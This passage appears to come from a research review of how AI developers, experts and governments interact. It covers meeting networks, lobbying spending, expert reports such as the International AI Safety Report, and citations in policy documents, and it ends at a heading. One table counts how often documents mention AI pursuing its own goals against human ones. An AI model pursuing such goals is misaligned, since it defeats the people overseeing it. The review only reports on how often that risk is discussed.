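A two-mode network links two kinds of things, here organisations and meetings. It can be stored as a table with a row for each organisation and a column for each meeting, containing a 1 where the organisation attended and a 0 where it did not. The strength of the connection between two organisations is the number of columns in which both have a 1. Counting this for every pair turns the two-mode network into an ordinary network of organisations.

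The roundtable had 11 participants, and each pair counts as tied because both attended, which gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 ties. Google DeepMind has ten of these ties, including one to the Centre for the Governance of AI and one to the TUC. The list can't show whether Google DeepMind's representative spoke to either.

One common correction gives each tie less weight as the meeting grows. The physicist Mark Newman proposed it for scientific papers with many authors. If *n* organisations attend:

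Weight of each tie = 1 / (*n* − 1)

With 11 organisations, each tie has a weight of 1/10, or 0.1. Google DeepMind's ten ties now add up to 1, so the roundtable counts as one meeting split equally among the other ten organisations. All 55 ties add up to 5.5. Weights are summed across meetings, so two organisations that met at two roundtables of this size would have a tie of 0.2.

The correction reduces the effect of large meetings but doesn't remove it. For example, in April 2025 Vallance attended a quarterly board meeting of the drug company AstraZeneca. DSIT's entry for the meeting lists 74 names, or 69 without exact repeats.

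| Meeting | Organisations listed | Ties | Weight of each tie | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one with a minister | 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Labour-market roundtable | 11 | 55 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| AstraZeneca board meeting | 69 | 2,346 | 0.015 | 34.5 |

Without weights, the board meeting creates about 43 times as many ties as the roundtable. Even with weights, it counts for more than six times as much, because a meeting's total weight is always *n*/2. A single entry about medicines could therefore dominate a network meant to describe AI policy.

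Many of those 69 organisations may not have been represented. The entry includes fragments of job titles, such as "SVP, Global Medical" and "Search International & Growth", which suggests that someone copied the board members' other jobs from their biographies. Taken at face value, the entry would still link Google to Stanford University, Nestlé and the American Red Cross.

The AstraZeneca entry is an extreme case, but the records of the labour-market roundtable also need cleaning. The roundtable is listed once under Kyle and once under Clark, and four organisations are named differently in the two rows. The CBI, for instance, appears by its initials in one and its full name in the other. A program that treated each spelling as a separate organisation would find 15 organisations and 89 different ties, and would count 21 of those ties twice.

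The problem in the table's top row is the most serious one for studying frontier developers. A one-to-one meeting has no second organisation to link to the developer, so a network of organisations omits all 15 of the developers' one-to-one meetings. It would show Google DeepMind's ten ties from the roundtable but not the private meeting between Hassabis and Kyle.

Keeping ministers in the network means that their one-to-one meetings with organisations count as ties. Kyle and OpenAI, for example, would have a strong tie from five such meetings in 2025. Researchers can put large roundtables in a separate network, or drop meetings above a certain size and check whether the conclusions change. Links between ministers and organisations are the right measure for studying access to ministers, while links among organisations are better suited to studying coalitions.

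### Lobbying spending in the United States

No US law requires cabinet secretaries to publish regular lists of their meetings, as British ministers do, so researchers often rely on lobbying spending instead. Anthropic reported $1.97 million for the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million. Older technology companies spend much more. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, or roughly $6 million a quarter, nearly twice Anthropic and OpenAI's combined total. But Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and competition law, and companies don't have to divide their total between issues, so researchers can't tell from its filings whether it spends more than Anthropic on AI policy.

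Spending is also a poor measure of contact because it includes salaries, research and preparation as well as time with officials. For example, one company might pay a law firm $300,000 to draft amendments and hold two meetings in the Senate, while another pays an employee $60,000 to make 80 calls to congressional offices.

Some valuable contact costs almost nothing. A chief executive who calls a cabinet secretary once a month probably won't have to register as a lobbyist, because the law exempts employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for the company. When companies report their lobbying spending, they can use either the lobbying law's definition of lobbying or a broader one from tax law, which includes work on state legislation. Two companies that do the same work could report different totals as a result.

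Lobbying spending also does not measure success. Companies have most reason to spend when a bill threatens them, so the biggest spender may be losing. If the bill fails, other opponents may have defeated it, or it may never have had the votes. A better test would be to follow one proposal, record what each company asked for, and compare those requests with successive drafts. A close match would be better evidence of influence than a dollar total, though not proof.

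### The White House Accord

A lobbying report can show that a company contacted the White House, but not what happened at a particular meeting. A White House roundtable in September 2026 had an unusually visible result, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not just systems that surpass humans. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

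Deadlines for the commitments were set on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The deadlines give researchers something to check, unlike most meetings between companies and governments. By January, researchers should be able to ask each company which auditor it hired, what the auditor may examine and whether the auditor can publish its findings. The order of the dates is awkward, however, because companies must choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

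Meeting the deadline would be only modest evidence that the White House changed the companies' behaviour. OpenAI already paid outside assessors, and Anthropic and Google had already let METR examine their internal systems. A company could also relabel an existing safety team or appoint an auditor it had planned to hire anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a company created a team it had previously lacked, or gave an auditor records it had refused to share before September.

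## Expert reports, advisory panels and international dialogues

Expert reports usually name their authors and often their reviewers, which is more detail than most meeting registers give. But the reports seldom show whose comments changed the text.

### How governments find advisers

Governments advertise for some of the advice they want. *Overton Engage* (Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of public invitations to academics, such as fellowships, consultations and departments' lists of research questions. Wincott and colleagues used software to compare 5,059 British invitations with papers that British universities published from 2020 to 2025, and it found at least one paper on a closely related subject for 97.3% of the invitations. A match doesn't show that the paper's author saw the invitation, and *Overton Engage* cites earlier research which found that informal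 networks and prior relationships often shape who takes part.

Three large exercises on frontier AI used different ways of choosing experts and handling disagreement.

| | International AI Safety Report | California frontier AI report | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | British government | Governor Gavin Newsom | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Who chose the experts | The chair chose the writers; governments nominated an advisory panel | Newsom chose three leaders, who brought in colleagues | The Commission chose the chairs; others applied to take part |
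| Who commented on drafts | Outside experts, the panel, companies, civil society | 24 named reviewers, then the public | Companies, academics, civil society, governments |
| What happens to disagreement | The chair decides; panel members may have dissent noted | The writers summarised criticism without names | The chairs decided |
| Must officials respond? | No | No | Yes, the Commission and member states had to assess the code |

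### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher in Montreal, to chair the review. Britain also agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home, according to the UK government (2025).

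The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. The countries that attended the Bletchley summit nominate the panel, which meets at least twice for each report. If panel members can't agree, the chair decides, but they may have their differing views noted. The report can't recommend policies.

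The panel includes both academics and officials. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists a University of São Paulo researcher as Brazil's nominee and a member of the European AI Office as the EU's. One listed nominee can also represent conversations with many people. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described the role as a conduit to the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

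Seoighe also made the only two objections on the page of "differing views" in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024. One was that the report's tone was too negative and could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever governments did. The other asked for more on society and human rights. The report's 75 contributors said they still disagreed on several major questions, so two objections from one of the 32 panel members are a poor measure of the contributors' disagreement.

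Companies' role has grown since then. Bengio deliberately excluded them from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's panel nominee worked for Sony. For the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with 30 civil society organisations. None of the writers is listed as working for a frontier developer, and they could reject any comment. But the published report does not include the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether a company persuaded the writers to soften a passage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

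Even the list of reviewers does not fully show company involvement, because it gives no employers for dozens of "informal reviewers", including James Manyika, a Google executive.

The secretariat also has influence, because under the original rules it collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. In 2026 it had nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute. So UK AISI, a government body that tests developers' models, also helped manage a report that those developers reviewed.

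The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel in 2024 but declined to back the 2026 report. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write it, so academic contact continued without official support.

The report has come out five times in 21 months, which is often for a review of this size. The publications were an interim report, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates between the full reports, one of which was the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

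### California's report and the law that followed

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models. He asked three people for advice on governing AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their team published a draft report in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

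The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the criticism without saying who made it, so readers can't tell whether an objection came from a developer, a professor or both. Some respondents objected to comparisons with tobacco and oil companies because AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. According to the final text, the comparison does not imply that AI companies have the same motives.

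The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents, and that outside evaluators have legal protection. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that September. The act protects whistleblowers, provides for incident reporting and requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

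The order of events helps show which provisions the report influenced. State senator Scott Wiener had put whistleblower protections in the bill by the end of February, before the draft report appeared, so the report can't have been their source. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, about three weeks after the final report, and credited the working group. That is good evidence of influence, though Wiener wanted the governor's signature and so had a reason to credit the governor's own experts.

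The legislature did not follow all of the advice. The act requires no outside evaluation. It defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using computing power alone and against using most of the general measures of company size.

### The EU code of practice and scientific panel

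The EU involved companies more directly. The AI Act called for a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could meet their legal duties. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write it. From September 2024, nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on three drafts through four working groups. Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops.

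The final code came out in July 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission and member states approved it in August. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This suggests that Meta and xAI did not get everything they wanted, though the companies that signed the whole code may not have either.

The act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below the act's numerical thresholds. The Commission can then use its enforcement powers but doesn't have to. Neither of the other two exercises gave researchers a formal way to prompt action against a particular model. If the Commission published the alerts and its replies, researchers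 would have a dated record of advice and response.

### The same experts in several places

The three advisory exercises had some of the same advisers. Of the 47 authors and reviewers listed in the California report, 11 also wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 international report. Three of the 11 also chaired or vice-chaired working groups on the EU code: Bengio, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

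This overlap can make advice more consistent between governments, but it also makes agreement among the reports weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Bommasani and colleagues say they built on the international report for their account of AI's abilities and risks.

Less prominent committees can produce very different advice. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 US states had set up AI committees and 18 had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents, mostly academic research. These were the clearest differences:

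| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons in state reports, but the 16% in its table is more plausible because three of 18 reports is just under 17%. With so few reports, the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the first gap, on AI that pursues its own goals, is not. If each state report had a 48% chance of mentioning such AI, the chance that all 18 would omit it would be 0.52¹⁸, or less than one in 100,000.

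The comparison doesn't show that the committees ignored researchers. The repository is made up of documents written to classify AI's risks, while many committees were asking how state agencies could use AI. Vermont's report dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, so the comparison leaves out the state's frontier AI report, which does discuss loss of control.

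The committees' choice of outside experts may still have mattered. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues believe that industry also had a central role in most other states, but they give a full breakdown only for New Jersey.

### Which academics appear in the news

Officials may also use the news to find experts to call. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined the 150 most-cited academic AI researchers in each of Britain and the United States. The 49 researchers with an industry affiliation, 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the group's news mentions but only 18.3% of its academic citations.

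The 49 averaged about nine times as many news mentions as the others. After adjusting for field, career length, gender and citations, the institute estimated the ratio at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, with a large margin of error. It found no significant link between a researcher's citations and news mentions.

Company press offices are one plausible explanation. Journalists told the institute that they were short of time and tended to return to sources who had given them good quotes. But companies also hire academics who are already famous, so fame could lead to the affiliation. Twelve of the 300 researchers received 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of those 12 had strong industry ties.

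The news data end in September 2019, before most people had heard of OpenAI, so the percentages may be very different now. The study also didn't measure whether officials consult the academics they see in the news. A researcher could test that by comparing news mentions with the membership of advisory panels formed later.

### Should NeurIPS lead on consensus?

One way to involve more academics would be to use a conference they already attend. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the AI field has plenty of ways to produce evidence and a good way to summarise it, the international report, but no process for working out what scientists agree on. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and Bommasani considers it more inclusive than an appointed panel and more respected than rival conferences.

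The model for international expert reports on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. They use standard terms to express uncertainty. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

Bommasani proposes three cheap trials: a year-round working group, a conference track for papers that review or reconcile evidence, and debates paired with surveys of researchers' views. The trials could start with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which model tests are reliable and how to decide which models a law should cover.

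Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, but Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. Others would say that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed, and that people who disagree about the biggest risks may still agree on how to measure them.

That answer works for narrow technical questions but less well for extreme risks. Bommasani concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead it to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about these outcomes. A consensus statement on whether people could lose control of AI might contain very little, while a survey would at least show how experts' opinions differ.

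Industry influence seems a harder problem. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money, and many attendees work for them. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can skip that paper, whereas everyone who works for a developer has a stake in which safety tests become standard. So NeurIPS would probably have to report the views of company and university researchers separately.

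Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN formed its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and presented its first report in July 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested letting an advisory council change the wording of such reports by a two-thirds vote, with dissenting notes, to encourage political support. That could prevent one country from blocking a report, but it would let a majority overrule the scientists, which the IPCC's procedure does not allow.

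### Summits

Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the first four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Bommasani thinks the summits are too political for scientific work. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to every kind of AI risk, including threats to humanity as a whole. At the 2025 summit Vice President J.D. Vance said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

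Company leaders have gained a more formal place at other international meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies joined national leaders for a working lunch at the G7 summit in June 2026. A month later, a new UN-backed commission that includes heads of state and executives from Anthropic and Google held its first meeting in Geneva.

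All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that same week, which received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is useful evidence that priorities differed, but it doesn't show whether the two days of talks reduced the difference.

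| Forum | Main participants | How often it meets | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies, researchers | Four from November 2023 to February 2026 | Declarations and their signatories |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics, civil society | July 2026; next in May 2027, with no later session yet authorised | Speeches and official documents |
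| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports yearly during a three-year term | Members and reports |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, mainly Chinese and Western | Four meetings from October 2023 to July 2025 | Joint statements and their signatories |
| US-China official dialogue | Government officials | Announced in September 2026 | Each government's own account |

### Contact between rival countries

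Scientists from different countries can keep talking even when their governments are not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The meetings are unofficial, or "track two" in diplomatic terms, so participants cannot commit a government to anything. The organisers publish joint statements but no transcripts.

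Government officials can help to produce expert reports. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a document on priorities for AI safety research, lists two people from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, among its five writing coordinators. Professors from UC Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua University in Beijing helped to plan it. All contributors took part in a personal capacity, so the document links American and Chinese researchers but does not record an agreement between their governments.

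Records of other unofficial meetings contain even less that can be counted. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI, but its rules kept speakers anonymous. Anonymity may make people franker, but it also hides who spoke to whom.

Official talks between the United States and China have become more regular. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

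The US and Chinese governments described the November talks differently. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

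The incident channel may be even harder to study. If it works, officials could use it to explain a dangerous AI failure before the other side mistakes the failure for an attack, and both governments would have good reasons to keep that exchange secret. Outsiders could check whether each country had named a contact point and tested the line, but only if the governments disclosed this.

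## Public comments and research citations in policy documents

Public comments are far easier to study than confidential channels between governments. When a US agency asks for views on AI policy, it usually publishes the replies, including the sources that companies, professors and campaigners cite. Government reports also cite research, and databases now collect millions of those citations.

### How notice and comment works

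Congress often passes broad laws and leaves federal agencies to write the detailed rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Most agencies post the proposal and the comments on regulations.gov, in a file called a docket. Anyone can comment, so a graduate student and OpenAI have the same formal right to take part.

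Agencies also publish requests for information to gather facts and opinions without proposing a rule. A request may lead to a report, a rule years later, or nothing.

### Who cites what

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources that commenters cited to federal agencies. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and were followed by a government response, such as guidance or a report.

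The dockets received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed campaign letters, such as nearly identical complaints from an animator and a small-business owner about AI companies training on creative work. That left 2,664 comments, which came from only 26 of the dockets, according to one of the study's regressions. The results therefore represent organisations that write long submissions much better than they represent the general public.

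The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check its accuracy, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 80% of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the real citations, depending on the type. Of the 26,540 citations they classified, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

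Longer comments contain more citations, so a raw count would favour whoever writes the most. The researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length, while allowing for the habits of particular organisations and the differences between dockets. Its estimates amount to this formula:

Expected citations = 4.0 × group ratio × (comment length / typical length)^1.26

A university comment would have 2.40 times as many citations as a business comment of the same length. At typical length, that is nearly ten citations for a university and about four for a business. Doubling the length of either comment would multiply its citations by about 2.4 (2^1.26).

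| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

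† Not statistically distinguishable from businesses.

The paper gives two values for how many more research articles universities cite. The table uses 8.16, from one of the paper's figures, but its text gives 7.84, which matches the coefficients in its appendix. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from about 4.6 to 14.6.

Universities clearly give regulators more published research than businesses do, but businesses may still give them plenty of technical information. A developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and a technical report on its website may count as a website rather than as research. The business group includes companies of every kind, so the ratios may not hold for Anthropic or OpenAI. Trade associations often represent the same firms and cite far more legal and government sources, which suggests some companies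 leave the legal argument to them.

Regulators often receive AI research before it has passed peer review. Preprints made up 41.9% of the 4,451 research citations whose status Tran and colleagues could compare. Groups of commenters did not differ reliably in how often they cited preprints once the researchers accounted for individual organisations' habits. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the others may be too recent to have done so.

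More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Tran and colleagues found that 15.6% of the research businesses cited was their own, while 40.3% of the research universities cited was their own. This contradicts the paper's discussion section, which says that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses differed in the kind of work they chose, with preprints making up 75 of their 117 citations to their own research.

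The paper's title comes from Pielke's four roles for experts. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite fewer and rely on websites. The counts don't justify those labels. A campaign group could cite court rulings, news stories and 30 papers in support of a single ban, and it would still be an issue advocate. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment supports. Finding that out would require reading the comments.

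### Whether comments change rules

The study also can't show whether regulators used any of this evidence. Many of the dockets have not produced a rule, so there is often no outcome to examine. The study did not examine why commenters cited a source, and it left out dockets that got no government response.

Tran and colleagues report mixed findings from research on subjects other than AI. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence on rules, but later work, much of it by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters did have more influence. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If AI regulators also value such comments, a university's extra citations could help it influence rules.

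An agency can cite a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court. So a count of how often an agency mentions OpenAI's comment will reflect the agency's legal caution as well as OpenAI's influence.

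As with lobbying, comparing requests with successive drafts would be a better test, and it is easier here because the requests are public. But several commenters may ask for the same change, and a company may have already asked for it in a private meeting. There are also few finished AI rules to study.

### How Overton links research to policy

Most research on policy citations now uses Overton, a database launched in 2019. It defines policy documents as those written mainly for or by policymakers, so it includes think tank reports as well as government papers.

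Overton collects these documents from the web and looks for text that resembles a reference. It then searches for the title, year and other details in Crossref, a registry of research publications. A match gives the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers can use to look up the authors and their employers in another database. Researchers can then count policy citations of professors' papers separately from those of developers' papers.

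Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.7% had at least one scholarly reference.

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
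| Other | 0.3% | 68.3% |

These figures imply that think tanks and intergovernmental organisations, which publish only 14% of the documents, publish nearly half of those that cite research. If a paper has 20 policy citations, most of them may come from think tank reports that no official has read. Studies of contact with governments should therefore count government documents separately.

The figure for governments may be low because officials don't use much research, or because they read it without citing it. Overton also misses some references, especially those in Japanese and Chinese documents and those to work without a DOI. Missing DOIs could be a particular problem for AI, because safety reports on developers' websites usually don't have them, so a ministry could base a whole paper on such reports and appear to cite no research.

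Another measure is the share of papers that policy documents cite. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) found that policy documents in the Overton database had cited 3.9% of more than 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019. An earlier study, which Murat and colleagues describe, used the Altmetric database and found that 1.12% of papers from 2012 to 2018 had been cited. Papers in the two studies had different amounts of time to collect citations, but much of the gap probably comes from what each database covers.

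### The most-cited scientists

Policy documents cite some scientists far more than others. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) studied 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations such as the UN and the World Bank cited in documents from 2015 to 2023. It sorted the papers into 23 fields and split the credit for each paper equally among its authors. It then counted how many of the top-ranked scientists accounted for 30% of a field's cited papers, and called them "policy-influential scientists".

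In climate modelling it took 258 people, or 0.62% of the field's cited scientists. In data science and AI it took 3.5%, so citations were more widely spread. The 300 most-cited scientists in climate modelling formed a single close network of co-authors, while that of their counterparts in data science and AI had no clear centre.

The difference may have shrunk since 2023, when the data end. The first International AI Safety Report came out after that, and several prominent researchers have since advised on the international, Californian and European exercises. The category also covers data science in general, so the pattern for AI safety could be quite different.

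Intergovernmental organisations had cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but a paper's chance of being cited exceeded 10% if one of its authors already had at least eight cited papers. To find out whether these scientists just work on more relevant subjects, Asatani and colleagues used software to match climate papers with similar abstracts, which produced 2,450 pairs. In each pair, only one paper had an influential scientist among its authors. The two papers had no authors in common and were published no more than a year apart.

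Policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap. The comparison makes it less likely that subject matter explains the whole gap, but it is seriously flawed because the researchers used policy citations both to identify influential scientists and to measure their success.

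Classing scientists as influential because several of their papers were cited in policy documents can by itself create a gap in citation rates between them and other scientists. Imagine 1,000 scientists who each write ten papers, all with the same 10% chance of a policy citation. By luck, about 70 would have three or more cited papers. If a researcher labelled those 70 "influential", 32% of their papers would have been cited, compared with 8% of everyone else's, even though nobody had better contacts or did better work.

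Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference in the climate data, but there are other candidates:

- **Journals:** Intergovernmental organisations cited 6.9% of papers in *Nature*, about ten times the average for all journals. The matching did not take account of where papers appeared.
- **Quality:** Two papers can have similar abstracts while one has better data or a more useful model.
- **Self-citation:** At least 97 of the 258 influential scientists had written for the IPCC, whose reports count as policy documents. Some may have cited their own papers.

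A fairer test would identify influential scientists from citations up to, say, 2018 and compare papers published afterwards. It would also match papers by journal and exclude policy documents that the scientists had helped to write. The 97 IPCC authors are better evidence of contact than the matched pairs, because writing a report for governments is a form of contact with them.

### Research cited in AI policy documents

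*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton to study AI policy documents worldwide. It found that the number of documents had risen substantially since 2018 and that the United States was the hub for producing and funding the research cited in them. Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* featured prominently.

This is a little surprising in a field that publishes so much of its work as preprints. Officials may prefer famous journals, or Overton's method may be better at finding journal articles. Tran and colleagues searched public comments directly for preprint identifiers and found many. Applying their method to a sample of government AI reports would help settle the question.

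*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) examines references to arXiv in academic papers that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy", not in policy documents. The share of American papers with at least one such reference rose from 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024. The study's text and tables give different figures for some years. For example, the American figure for 2018 is about 10.5% in the text but 31% in the table, and only the table's figure matches the underlying counts.

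The keywords may also have matched many papers unrelated to government, because in reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

Tran and colleagues compare their preprint figure with one from a related paper by Suh and Daniene Byrne, which they say covers AI policy documents. Suh, Bang and Han state in their study that they did not examine official policy documents. If Suh and Byrne used the same kind of data, the comparison is mistaken.

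Research can also reach governments through other organisations' reports. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) analysed 1.2 million government documents with at least one reference. Of these, 52% cited only other policy documents, 24% only research and 24% both. Which sources governments cite also depends on their resources. African governments took 13% of their policy references from their own country, compared with 73% in a group made up mainly of Western European countries.

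Higham, Buarque and Baisden (2025), in *Evidence-Based Policymaking and Public Management*, traced these indirect routes in New Zealand's environmental policy. Three government bodies directly cited 23,252 pieces of research. They also cited reports by intergovernmental organisations, and those reports cited more than 92,000 pieces. Higham and colleagues conclude that most of the science in New Zealand's policy arrives indirectly.

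That may be too strong, because these intergovernmental reports cited an average of 255 publications each, and an official who takes one statistic from a report has not used all 255. But this indirect route is probably important in AI. A ministry that relies on the International AI Safety Report may cite only the report, which leaves no direct link to the academics whose experiments the report describes. Researchers could trace the indirect links through the report's reference list, as long as they count them separately from direct citations.

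### Decorative citations, uncited influence and delay

Officials add some citations to support decisions they have already made. Higham and colleagues note that critics call this "policy-based evidence-making". Political loyalties can also affect the choice of sources. Tran and colleagues describe an American study that compared the papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party. Only 5% of those papers were cited by both sides.

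The surrounding text can help identify decorative citations. A paper that supplies the threshold used in a rule probably influenced the rule more than one of six papers listed after a general remark about innovation. Dates also help, because a paper published after the decision can't have informed it, although an early draft might have.

Research can also influence policy without being cited. A professor might persuade an official over the phone, or an adviser might read a preprint and repeat its argument in a confidential memo. Laws rarely cite academic papers, so California's frontier AI act might not cite a study that influenced it through the governor's expert report. Interviews with the people who wrote a document could show how often this happens.

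Policy citations are also slow to appear. Asatani and colleagues found that papers in most fields took an average of one to two years to receive their first one. Papers by influential scientists were usually cited sooner. These averages are probably too low, because the data cover only nine years and leave out papers that officials had not yet cited. They are still much shorter than the 17 years that Siar cites for research to reach policy and practice, perhaps because a citation can come long before practice changes.

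A safety paper published in late 2026 will have few policy citations at first, whatever its eventual influence. A fair comparison would use papers from the same year and count citations to each over the same period after publication, such as two years.

### Can demands for evidence delay regulation?

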